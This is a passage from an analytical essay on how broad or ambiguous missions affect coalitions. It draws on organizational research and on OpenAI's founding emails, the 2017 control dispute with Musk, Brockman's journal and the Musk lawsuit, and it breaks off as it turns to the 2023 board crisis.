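| Which goals come first | Number of long-term and annual goals | Worse for managerial effectiveness only |

Agencies with harder-to-read missions did better on two measures, but this is weak evidence for broad goals because the readability formula counts long words and long sentences. It would score "Do good" as a very clear mission, although people could disagree about what it requires. The rows on rules and indicators come closer to measuring whether anyone has turned the mission into something definite, and in those rows greater ambiguity was consistently associated with worse performance.

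These correlations don't show that vague goals caused the low ratings, and the ratings themselves are employees' opinions. An agency that pays pensions can check whether the right sum arrived on time, but an agency responsible for diplomacy will struggle to find such an indicator. If diplomacy is also more frustrating work, its employees may rate their agency lower for reasons unrelated to its goals. Chun and Rainey controlled for many other characteristics of the agencies, but the difficulty of a job is hard to measure.

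Jung tried to avoid the last problem by using scores that the White House budget office had given to 767 federal programs. Programs with less specific targets, deadlines and measures of success scored lower. But the goals and the scores came from the same rating exercise, so part of the result may come from raters preferring measurable goals. Neither study provides much evidence about coalitions breaking up, since a federal agency generally keeps operating even when its staff disagree about its mission.

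### A ten-year example

An invented example shows when postponing the dispute is a mistake. Two partners can produce 10 units of value a year together for ten years, and nothing apart. If they settle the meaning of their goal before they start, there is a 50 percent chance that one of them will leave. If both stay, they produce 100 units over the ten years. The expected value of settling first is therefore 50 units.

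If they leave the goal vague, they are sure to work together in the first year, but at the end of each year there is a 10 percent chance that a dividing decision breaks them up. The chance that they are still together is 0.9 in the second year, 0.81 in the third and about 0.39 in the tenth. The value they can expect to produce is

10 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … + 0.39) ≈ 65.1

The chance of a break at or before the end of the tenth year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If a break causes a loss of 10 whenever it comes, the expected loss is about 6.5. Vagueness is then worth about 58.6, more than settling first.

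Now suppose that a break destroys everything the partners have produced so far, which is 10 at the end of the first year, 20 at the end of the second, and so on up to 100. They end up with the full 100 if they get through all ten years without a break, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, and with nothing otherwise. Vagueness is now worth about 34.9, much less than settling first.

Which choice is better depends mainly on how fast the harm from a break grows. If the harm rises by about 3.6 a year instead of 10, the two choices are equally good. The partners also have to guess how likely a frank discussion is to drive one of them away. If that chance is above 65 percent, vagueness is the better choice even when the harm rises by 10 a year. Vagueness is also better if the yearly risk of a break is below about 6.7 percent.

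The result depends on what the partner left behind could produce alone. If that were 6 a year, settling first would do slightly better even when a break always means a loss of 10, so people with good alternatives have less reason to put off the discussion. The example also assumes that an agreed meaning holds for ten years, which makes settling first look better than it should.

Postponing a dispute can increase the harm to an organization without increasing it for everyone involved. A split at OpenAI in 2016 would have affected a small research group, whereas in November 2023 nearly all the staff of a large company were threatening to leave. Individual researchers may well have had less to lose from a split by 2023, because other companies were eager to hire people with experience of building large models. The people best able to force a split may therefore lose the least from it.

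### "AGI" as a shared goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make a related case against AGI as the goal of the whole field. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, two of which closely resemble postponing a dispute. The "Illusion of Consensus" arises when people share a term and wrongly assume that they share a goal. "Generality Debt" arises when researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but take more work to fix later.

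One of their examples is OpenAI, whose Charter defines AGI by the work it can do. According to press reports from December 2024, under an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The two companies had money at stake in the definition and apparently wanted a financial threshold that could be checked. The Charter gives no such figure, and few of its readers would have guessed it.

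Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask researchers to state highly specific goals, to pursue many of them at once, and to give more communities and disciplines a say in choosing them. Computing power could be spread over several approaches instead of going mostly to AGI. They also warn of "conceptual arbitrage," in which the people who build the systems can fill in the details of a loose goal to suit themselves while outsiders still believe the system does something else.

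They think open disagreement about other contested terms, such as privacy and fairness, is healthy. Openly acknowledging that people understand the goal differently may therefore be an easier remedy than defining it exactly. The engineer and the researcher would still have disagreed about publishing the model, but neither could have accused the other of breaking a promise.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue against keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better, though they concede that some researchers have made thoughtful attempts to do so. They say that people embrace AGI largely because they want a single vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that a careful definition can't undo the hype now attached to the word.

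Their own proposal shows how hard broad goals are to avoid. If the field does want a unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is about as broad as OpenAI's mission. They would rely on inclusive, democratic deliberation, rather than the wording, to settle what it requires. Their advice also suits a research field better than a company training one large model, which can't pursue hundreds of goals without conflict the way hundreds of university groups can.

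### Coalitions that exact wording would prevent

Without a broad goal there may be no coalition at all, yet critics of broad goals tend to compare a vague coalition with a clear one. Jung cites the political scientist Theodore Lowi's point that a bill often needs ambiguous language to win a majority. In her study of policies on personal information in the United States and Britain, Priscilla Regan similarly found that clearer goals threatened more people's territory, caused more conflict and left room for fewer changes.

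Having no coalition isn't always a loss, though. If OpenAI's founders had argued about publication in 2015 and failed to agree, they might have started two smaller laboratories, each with a clearer purpose. Whether that would have been worse depends partly on whether either could have raised enough money and partly on one's view of building AGI quickly. Someone who thinks the race to AGI is the main danger might welcome one fewer well-funded competitor.

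Hart has since given a reason to leave gaps in an agreement even when filling them would be easy. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2024) argue in *More is Less* that a clause covering one situation also influences what people expect in other situations. For example, OpenAI's Charter promises to help another developer and says that a better-than-even chance of success would typically trigger that promise. If a rival had a 40 percent chance, one faction could argue that OpenAI should already be preparing to help, and another that it should keep competing because the drafters had chosen a higher figure. Without a number in the Charter, the factions would have one less point to dispute.

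This defence works best for people who already have the same idea of a fair compromise, and they need it least. In the model, leaving a gap is clearly better for them because they can renegotiate without much trouble. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart point out that when each side feels entitled to everything, an extra clause can't make the disagreement any worse. People with incompatible readings of a mission are closer to this second case, so their best reason for leaving it vague is that some of them would otherwise refuse to join.

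## The case that power, and not wording, decides

Cynics reject an assumption that defenders and critics of broad goals share, that the wording makes a real difference to what a coalition does. They think that people stay in a coalition only as long as it serves their interests, and that while they stay, the goal means whatever the person with interpretive authority says it means. Interpretive authority is the recognized power to say what a shared goal requires in a given case. Sam Altman was already proposing how to assign it in 2015, when he suggested that five people would decide the unclear cases.

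Suppose a laboratory's mission is to benefit humanity, and its chief executive wants to sell a new model that its safety researchers want to withhold. If the chief executive needs nobody's approval, the laboratory sells the model and justifies the decision by saying that wide access benefits humanity. If the researchers have a veto, the laboratory withholds the model and says that caution benefits humanity. Someone who knew who had the final say could have predicted the decision without reading the mission.

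People who argue this way often make two claims that are hard to reconcile. They say that ambiguity protects the powerful, who can pick the reading that suits them and deny having promised anything else. They also say that ambiguity is only a symptom of conflicting interests and has little effect of its own. But deniability helps the powerful only if a clear promise would have been harder to break. The first claim therefore implies that exact wording would sometimes restrain them, which would be surprising if ambiguity were only a symptom.

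### Privileged positions and deniability

The third function Eisenberg gave to ambiguity in 1984 is that it "amplifies existing source attributions and preserves privileged positions". Source attributions are what listeners already believe about the speaker. When a chief executive says "we will release this responsibly", employees who admire her hear a promise of care, while those who distrust her hear an excuse. Being specific can hurt a leader with a good reputation, because it may disappoint some of the people who had been giving her the benefit of the doubt.

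Ambiguity also makes it easier to back out of commitments. According to Cappellaro and colleagues, Eisenberg argues that an organization that speaks ambiguously leaves all the interpretation to the listener and can then reject any interpretation that threatens it. For instance, it can withdraw from a partnership without losing face. OpenAI could similarly back out of its Charter's promise to help a careful rival by saying that the rival didn't qualify.

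Inside an organization, people who have to interpret an ambiguous instruction can also be blamed for misreading it. Cappellaro and colleagues quote the view that managers may keep instructions ambiguous "to make space for manipulation", since subordinates then carry that risk. An engineer whose manager wants a model "tested properly but out by Friday" can be blamed either for releasing it late or for overlooking a defect.

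Annette Markham observed something like this at Far End Design, a small design company, in a 1996 study based on interviews, company documents and her own field notes. According to the Institute for PR's *Ambiguous Communication*, the managers hoped to spark creativity by encouraging employees to direct themselves and describing their tasks only in ambiguous terms. Employees wanted more direction but couldn't get it, and when they acted on their own initiative, the managers gave them humiliating and sometimes vicious feedback. The employees felt more fear and confusion than freedom, and they ended up interpreting their managers' messages the way the managers told them to. They knew the ambiguity was causing problems but persuaded themselves that it was natural.

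This complicates the idea that ambiguity lets people with different aims work side by side, which assumes they are free to act on their own interpretations. At the British business school that Jarzabkowski and colleagues studied, senior academics could do so, and the managers couldn't talk them out of it. One plausible explanation, which neither study tested, is that a school can't easily replace professors with strong publication records, whereas designers at a small firm had more to fear from an argument with the boss.

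We also can't tell from Markham's case how much of the harm came from the ambiguity. Managers could humiliate their staff under detailed instructions too, although an employee could then at least show that she had followed them. The case does suggest looking at what happens to people at an AI laboratory who act on an unwelcome reading of its mission. If a researcher's career suffers because she delayed a release she thought would harm humanity, she has little practical freedom to interpret the mission.

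### "Alignment" and glosslighting

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, apply the suspicion about deniability to AI's technical vocabulary. Polysemy, in which one word has several related meanings, is mostly innocent. It becomes strategic when a speaker conveys different meanings to different audiences, or conveys two meanings to one audience while remaining able to deny one of them. A pun does this harmlessly. They call a more troubling kind "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". A speaker does this by using a technical term that evokes a familiar and often emotionally powerful meaning, while remaining able to fall back on the narrow definition when someone objects.

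LaCroix and colleagues give "alignment" as one example. In public debate, the word suggests moral harmony between AI systems and human values, but developers usually pursue something much narrower, such as training a model to give answers that people rate highly. LaCroix and colleagues suggest describing this literally, as how closely a model's outputs match the preferences of its developer or users. A government minister who hears that a new model is "better aligned" may conclude that it will act in the public interest. If it then serves a customer at the public's expense, the company can explain that "aligned" referred to the model's scores on certain tests.

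They also point out that programmers working on older, rule-based AI would have called unintended behavior a bug. They link the newer term "misalignment" to a change in practice, from correcting a program before release to managing a large system's behavior afterwards. The new word may also shift some of the blame away from programmers, since "misalignment" can sound like a fact about the machine, while a bug is plainly the programmer's mistake.

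LaCroix and colleagues call polysemy strategic if its misleading effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, even if nobody intends to deceive. A researcher who sincerely means the narrow definition can therefore still be glosslighting. This makes the charge easier to establish but weaker, because it no longer implies that anyone chose the word to escape a commitment. Their evidence consists of examples of how people use the terms. They didn't measure what ministers or investors understand by "alignment", and they don't document a developer who avoided an obligation because of the word's double meaning. Although some of their other examples, such as "reasoning", depend on a sceptical view of what AI models can do, the argument about "alignment" doesn't, since even a model that reasons very well can be aligned with its developer's wishes and not with the public's.

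They distinguish polysemous terms from "empty signifiers", a concept they take from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. A polysemous term has several fairly definite meanings that a speaker can emphasize for different audiences. An empty signifier is a word or phrase whose meaning has become indeterminate or widely contested, and it often unites people with different political demands. "Benefits all of humanity" is closer to an empty signifier, because OpenAI has no technical definition of "benefit" to fall back on. "AGI" is closer to a polysemous term like "alignment". It makes many people think of a machine with a humanlike mind, but OpenAI can fall back on the economic definition in its Charter.

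Who gains from an ambiguous term depends partly on whether it has a technical definition. Anyone can say what benefits humanity, and a nurse's opinion may be as good as a chief executive's. But the people who write a technical definition can tell outsiders that they have misunderstood it. LaCroix and colleagues argue that glosslighting gives those who control the language of AI an advantage over those who must rely on it to regulate or buy AI systems.

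### Goals kept apart from daily work

The claim that ambiguity is only a symptom draws on an older idea in sociology. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many of their departments, policies and official goals because society expects them to, whether or not they help with the work. A company may commission economic forecasts that nobody reads or believes. The forecasts still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can use them to show that they were prudent.

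Society's expectations of an organization often conflict with each other and with practical needs. Checking the work closely against official goals would only publicize these inconsistencies. The organization therefore "decouples" the two, keeping the goals on display while the work follows other considerations. One sign of this, according to Meyer and Rowan, is that "goals are made ambiguous or vacuous". Hospitals, for example, promise to treat patients rather than cure them, and they try to ignore data on cure rates. Decoupling reduces open conflict and lets an organization attract support from a wider range of outsiders. Defenders of broad goals say much the same about ambiguity, but in Meyer and Rowan's account the vague goals result from the conflicting demands.

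Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find results hard to judge, as with schools and research units. A customer can judge a car much more easily than a parent can judge an education. An AI laboratory's customers can likewise soon tell whether a model writes working code, but nobody can easily measure whether humanity has benefited. If Meyer and Rowan are right, such a laboratory will manage its products closely and make little effort to measure progress on its mission.

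Organizations can behave this way without hypocrisy. Meyer and Rowan thought the confidence people place in official goals was "in no way fraudulent", because people committed to the goals also work hard behind the scenes to keep things running. They also thought official goals were useful, since organizations that adopt the expected ones gain money, legitimacy and a better chance of survival. But they doubted that the goals steer daily work. Their theory therefore supports only part of the claim that wording has little effect, because a mission that attracts donors and recruits has an effect even if no manager consults it.

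### Who controls the money and the staff

Resource dependence theory offers one explanation of what determines an organization's actions if its official goals don't. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) examined how outside constraints affect organizations, with American defence contractors as one of its cases. The theory's basic idea, which comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson, is that A has power over B if A controls something that B values and can't get elsewhere (as summarized in *Resource Dependence Theory*, Davis and Cobb, 2009).

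Each side can have power over the other. General Motors depended on Fisher Body because few other companies could supply car bodies in volume, and Fisher depended on General Motors as its main buyer. An AI laboratory depends on a cloud company if no one else can provide enough computing power, and on its researchers if it can't replace them. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft both had this kind of leverage in November 2023.

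Organizations try to reduce or manage their dependence, and Davis and Cobb rank the ways of doing so by how much freedom the organization gives up. It gives up little by finding a second supplier, more by forming an alliance, and still more by giving the supplier a board seat, since it is "trading sovereignty for support". A merger is the most constraining. A laboratory could go through all these stages without changing a word of its mission, while outsiders gained increasing influence over what the mission meant in practice.

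The evidence for the theory is mixed. Early studies found that mergers were more common between industries that traded heavily with each other, as the theory implies. But Davis and Cobb warn that patterns across industries may not hold for individual companies. They compare this to the 2008 US presidential election, when well over 90 percent of African American voters supported Barack Obama, but states with larger Black populations gave him a slightly smaller share of the vote. By the 1990s, it had also become rare for companies to share directors with their major suppliers. In *More than a Metaphor*, Wry et al. (2013) cite Pfeffer himself when discussing the worry that the theory had become "little more than an appealing metaphor about organizations".

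Studies of mergers and boards also don't test whether a mission's wording matters. They show at most that power influences some decisions, which both defenders and critics of broad goals can accept. And if researchers judge who had power by who won, no evidence could show the theory to be wrong. A fair test would measure dependence before the dispute, for example how much of a laboratory's computing power came from one supplier, or how many of its researchers had offers from rivals.

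### What each view predicts

The views lead to different expectations about what happens when someone changes a goal's wording and when control of an organization changes hands.

| View | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad goals make cooperation possible | Supporters leave when someone defines the goal exactly | Supporters stay even though they dislike the definition |
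| Broad goals make a dispute costlier | Splits are more bitter the longer members have wrongly assumed they agreed | Late splits are as friendly as early ones |
| Ambiguity protects the powerful | Leaders resist exact wording even when it would cost them no supporters | Leaders volunteer definitions that others can enforce against them |
| Ambiguity is a symptom | Decisions change when control of money or staff changes, but not when the wording does | With the same backers and staff, new wording leads to different decisions |

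A leader's refusal to define a goal is therefore poor evidence of her motive by itself. She may be holding the coalition together if half the donors would leave over any definition, but if every donor would accept the proposed definition, she is more likely to be protecting her own freedom to decide. It is also informative when someone who was content with vague wording while in charge demands exact wording after losing control, because we would expect this if ambiguity favors whoever has the authority to interpret the goal.

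The claim that ambiguity is only a symptom is harder to test, because wording and power often change together. When a laboratory takes on a large investor and rewrites its mission in the same year, the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

### When words bind the powerful

One objection to both cynical claims is that even vague words sometimes restrain powerful people, because staff, donors and courts can invoke them. Meyer and Rowan themselves describe part of how this happens. An organization that fails to meet accepted standards may pay higher insurance premiums, lose support and strengthen its internal dissidents. They note that companies put up no-smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. An employee with asthma can still cite such a sign to ask that the rule be enforced.

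A resource dependence theorist could reply that staff and donors get their way only because they control labor and money, and that the words are a pretext. This is partly right, since a junior employee who quotes the mission on her own will probably achieve little. But wording can affect how many people act together. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, each of whom would threaten to resign over a broken promise only if at least 50 colleagues did too. If the promise was to "benefit humanity", each may doubt that the others see a breach. If it was to release nothing before an outside test, everyone can see that the test hasn't happened, and the threat becomes much more likely. The researchers are equally hard to replace either way, so the difference comes from the wording.

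Courts are a greater problem for the claim that wording has little effect. A judge supplies nothing the laboratory needs to operate, and she starts from the wording of its documents. The ban on private gain in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation gives her a firmer basis for a ruling than a promise to benefit humanity. Power still affects who can bring a case, because a plaintiff needs money and the legal right to sue. But money alone isn't enough. Musk lost his case against OpenAI because he sued too late.

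## Did OpenAI's founders know they meant different things?

The verdict in Musk's case didn't settle what OpenAI's founders had meant, so the best evidence is what they wrote at the time. Three explanations fit at least some of that evidence. The founders may have kept the goal vague on purpose, knowing that their supporters understood it differently. They may have sincerely agreed in 2015 and gradually come to disagree. Or they may have shared a specific interpretation of the goal that outsiders didn't know about.

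Most of the messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of court documents and emails that OpenAI published to answer Musk. Both sides chose what to release, and each had a reason to leave out whatever helped the other. The founders also discussed a good deal by phone.

### "For the good of the world"

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked Musk whether the firm should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". If someone was going to build AI anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first", and a nonprofit could ensure that the technology belonged to the world. On June 24 he proposed that the mission be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". He added that safety should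 be "a first-class requirement".

These two emails contain traces of all four readings of OpenAI's later mission. Altman wanted to build advanced AI first, spread access to it, avoid catastrophe and let the world own the result. He apparently saw no conflict among these aims because he thought distributing AI widely was the safest course. If so, he had no conflict to hide by leaving the goal broad.

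Altman expected unclear cases. He proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and that five people decide what to do when it wasn't obvious what that required: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would also keep discussing "what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", meaning which work to publish for anyone to use and modify. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

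Altman therefore knew the phrase was incomplete, and he said who would fill the gaps, much as Hart's theory of contracts would suggest. But neither man asked how the five would decide, and the panel never formed. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, lists only Altman, Musk and Christopher Clark as directors.

In November 2015 Altman proposed a more exact rule for the bylaws, requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". The researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule. Musk objected to the proposed corporate structure but did not comment on this rule. The founders may never have adopted it, since the table of contents of the bylaws that OpenAI sent to California lists no section on releasing technology. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation states more loosely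 that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

### Two drafts and a published text

On December 8, 2015, the day OpenAI filed that certificate, Musk sent Altman a draft of the opening paragraphs for the public announcement. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he wrote, and he wasn't sure Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, "totally gets that". But two weeks earlier Brockman had said that the announcement should mainly appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire, while Musk had wanted to aim it more at the general public.

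Altman sent back a revised version about an hour later. The text OpenAI published on December 11, which Conn copied that day, differs from both.

| Subject | Musk's draft | Altman's draft | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should benefit | "humanity as a whole" | The same | The same |
| Financial returns | No "obligation" to generate them | The same | No "need" to generate them |
| How widely to spread AI | "as broadly as possible" | "as broadly as possible" | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
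| Concentrated power | Power should not be "overly concentrated" | AI should not be "in the hands of the few" | No separate statement |
| Whose future | The one "desired by the sum of humanity" | Omitted | Omitted |
| What recruits must accept | Low pay | Low pay | Difficult work |

The broadest words, about benefiting humanity as a whole, stayed the same in every version, and neither man asked what they meant. Altman removed the most demanding phrase, which described the future "desired by the sum of humanity". To pursue that future, OpenAI would have had to find out what humanity desired, or at least explain how it would decide when people wanted different things. Altman gave no reason for the cut in his email, so we can't tell from it whether he thought the phrase was too exact, too grand or just badly written.

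Neither draft put a safety limit on spreading AI. Someone added the word "safely" in the next three days, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it on December 12. Two outlets recorded the word at the time, so the version on OpenAI's website, which lacks it, was almost certainly altered later. The addition counts against the idea that the founders were protecting a useful ambiguity, because a careful reader who wanted everything published could have noticed the limit and objected.

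Altman was much less careful when he spoke. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes him telling the journalist Steven Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". But only three weeks before the launch, he had proposed letting the board block a release. Journalists took the public version at face value. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available.

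### What "Open" meant

Alexander, a blogger who took the danger of AI seriously, thought this openness could be disastrous. He imagined a Dr. Good, who tests an AI until she is confident it is safe, and a Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes her methods before completing the tests, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on. The danger is greatest in a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from weak to superhuman too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake.

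On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Musk a link to this essay and asked for his counterarguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director. Sutskever largely conceded the point, writing that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI "after its built", but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

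Sutskever used "Open" to mean that everyone would share in the benefits, while much of the public took it to mean that everyone could see the research. Both definitions supported publishing research in 2016, when OpenAI had little to publish that could hurt anyone, but he expected them to call for different actions later. The email is unusual evidence because in it a founder predicts the decision on which the two definitions would disagree, says how he would decide, and notes a benefit of sharing research in the meantime.

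The recruitment clause matters because researchers gave up a lot of money to join. In February 2016 Brockman noted that Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered one founding researcher about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 plus a small share in Y Combinator's investments. If openness helped make up the difference, candidates would have wanted to know that the founders expected OpenAI to become less open. But Sutskever didn't propose keeping this from candidates, and he may have thought that years of open research would be attractive enough even if the openness didn't last. The emails don't record what the founders said in job interviews.

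"Yup" is also weak evidence of what Musk believed. He may have been agreeing with the whole email or only with its answer to Alexander. When OpenAI (2024) published the exchange that March, it argued that Musk had "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". That is a fair inference from his reply, but OpenAI's main text ended the quotation just before the clause about recruitment, the part most likely to embarrass the company.

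Eleven weeks later, Brockman drafted a similar answer for a fact checker at Wired magazine, who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away "ALL of its research". He wrote that giving it all away was the best approach in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". OpenAI would still give away "all the benefits of all of our research". He showed the draft to Musk, who replied, "Sounds good".

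This answer is hard to reconcile with a plan to deceive the public about openness, since Brockman volunteered the exception to a journalist. It is also milder than Sutskever's email, which accepted that OpenAI might not share the science at all. Brockman wrote only of delaying the release of dangerous technology, and he left out recruitment. His promise about the benefits went further than OpenAI's later policy, which from 2019 allowed its first investors to receive up to 100 times what they put in.

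The warning reached readers in a weaker form. In *Inside OpenAI* (Metz 2016), which Wired published that April, Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI would have "stuff that we are not quite ready to release", but the reason he gave was that researchers need time to develop an idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, rather than Brockman, raised the danger of giving everyone a harmful technology. By about 2017, OpenAI said more directly on its website that it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". In the registration form of the same year, it told California that it wanted to "openly share its plans and capabilities along the way", without an exception for safety concerns.

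### The 2017 talks about a company

By the summer of 2017, the founders thought they needed far more money than a nonprofit could easily raise. Sutskever wanted to increase the number of OpenAI's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, from 600 to 5,000, and he estimated that AGI would eventually require up to $10 billion in hardware. After a meeting on July 13, Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit structure was "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. OpenAI (2024) published that message to show that Musk had supported a for-profit.

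People who read the mission differently could disagree about whether to take investors' money, but the founders agreed. Musk had never been firmly attached to a pure nonprofit. Before the launch, he had suggested that an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better.

Musk's lawyers later gave a different impression, telling the court that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In notes of a September 2017 call, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is a "B-corp or C-corp or something". The founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation, and a C-corp is an ordinary company. Musk was describing the company he wanted to create, though he also said that the nonprofit should continue "in some form".

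OpenAI exaggerates in the other direction when it describes the plan discussed on the call as "the exact structure OpenAI has today". Nobody in the published notes says that the nonprofit would control the company, as it does now. Sutskever even found keeping the nonprofit beside an ordinary company "less appealing", because the company wouldn't be bound to the mission.

The talks broke down over control. Musk wanted between 50 and 60 percent of the shares and the right to appoint four directors, while the other founders would appoint three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. In August Brockman and Sutskever had told Shivon Zilis, their go-between with Musk, that they needed an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying" and said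 they should start their own company.

They nearly accepted Musk's terms anyway. But on September 20 they changed their minds and wrote to him that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", even though OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He told them they could either leave or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay".

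Musk and the others in this argument all said they were against an AGI dictatorship, and all feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. They disagreed about whether putting Musk in charge for the first few years would protect against that danger or be another form of it, and a promise to benefit humanity couldn't settle the question.

Brockman and Sutskever admitted in the same letter that they had "not been seriously considering the implications of success", because doing so had seemed arrogant. This suggests that in 2015 the founders hadn't thought hard enough about control to disagree about it, rather than that they were concealing a disagreement. The letter also has the clearest admission in the record that people kept quiet to hold the coalition together. The two kept their concerns to themselves because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners,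 and they had been "ready to sweep the long-term AGI control questions under the rug".

Musk was willing to move beyond the nonprofit while he expected to lead the new company, but he demanded a commitment to the nonprofit once the others refused him control. We'd expect this of someone who cares more about who interprets a goal than about how it is worded. But Musk explained his demand by saying he didn't want to provide "free funding for you to create a startup", and a donor with no interest in power could give the same reason.

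### Brockman's journal

Musk soon received some reassurance. Altman wrote on September 21 that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and the next day Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever "would like to continue with" that structure. Brockman's private notes from November 6 are less reassuring, and both sides have quoted them selectively.

Musk's lawyers quoted the conclusion that "we truly want the" B-corp. In OpenAI's longer excerpt, Sutskever says just before this that he has "some pref" for a B-corp but can be "made happy in the non-profit world". The lawyers also quoted Brockman's remark that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". They presented this as worry about concealing a plan. In the longer excerpt, he immediately drafts an alternative, saying that "right now we have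 these concerns" and that they wanted to see how fundraising went. He seems to be looking for something true to say. He also knew exactly what would make a commitment to the nonprofit false, whereas nobody could have said what would make a commitment to benefit humanity false.

Other lines in the longer excerpt hurt OpenAI. Brockman wrote, "The true answer is that we want him out." He expected Musk would be able to say, correctly, that they "weren't honest with him in the end" about wanting the for-profit "just without him". The lawyers' quotation left out the words "just without him". Brockman also thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". These passages read most naturally as worries about what would happen if the founders converted OpenAI behind Musk's back, but they also show that Brockman saw a difference between what Musk believed and what Brockman wanted.

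According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026), the judge ruled that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". That was enough to send the claim to a jury, but the judge did not find that he had intended to. *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Brockman testified at the trial that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. According to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Musk's lawyer also confronted him with a journal entry that OpenAI had left out of its post: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The entry suggests that he also had a personal motive, though people can want to get rich and still believe in a mission.

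Brockman's email to Musk of January 31, 2018, is harder to reconcile with the journal. Less than three months after writing that he truly wanted a B-corp, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit" to keep the moral high ground. But he also said that there was a "very large appetite for investments" and that Altman was working on a new way to raise money. Musk left the board in February. In March Zilis told him that Altman was considering investments with returns capped at 50 times the original sum, and in April Musk answered a draft of the Charter with "Sounds fine". Whatever he had believed in September, he had plenty of notice that OpenAI might take investors' money. He called the change "a bait and switch" in October 2022, after learning that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion.

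### Which explanation fits

The best explanation of the early record on openness is that the founders privately understood the term in the same way. Altman's proposed veto and Sutskever's email show that they expected to withhold some of their work, even as Altman publicly promised to release all of it. Outsiders soon had evidence of this, because Brockman acknowledged limits in Wired within five months of the launch and OpenAI's website later mentioned safety. But the recruitment motive stayed private for eight years. Someone who joined in December 2015 because of Altman's promise would have a stronger complaint than someone who joined in 2017.

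Sincere agreement explains more of the record on the nonprofit. Musk, Brockman and Sutskever accepted it in 2015 and doubted it together in July 2017. But they had never properly discussed who would control a successful OpenAI, so it would be misleading to say that their agreement on control eroded. Like the engineer and the researcher, they each assumed that the others shared their view, and they discovered their disagreement only when they had to divide shares and board seats.

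Deliberate ambiguity is the least supported explanation for the mission's wording. The best evidence for it is Sutskever's remark about recruitment, followed by the contrast between what Altman proposed privately and what he told Levy. Both concern openness, and neither shows that anyone chose the words about benefiting humanity because people would read them differently. No surviving message shows one founder proposing a more exact goal and another rejecting it to keep supporters. An earlier draft of the announcement might contain a more exact goal. Brockman sent Musk a link to that draft on November 22, 2015, but *OpenAI Email Archives* doesn't include the linked text.

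## Did the wording of the mission cause the OpenAI board crisis of 2023?

The five-person panel that Altman proposed in 2015 for unclear cases never formed, and by 2023 the nonprofit's board had that job. The wording of the mission probably didn't start the crisis that November, but it gave the two sides no way to settle their dispute.

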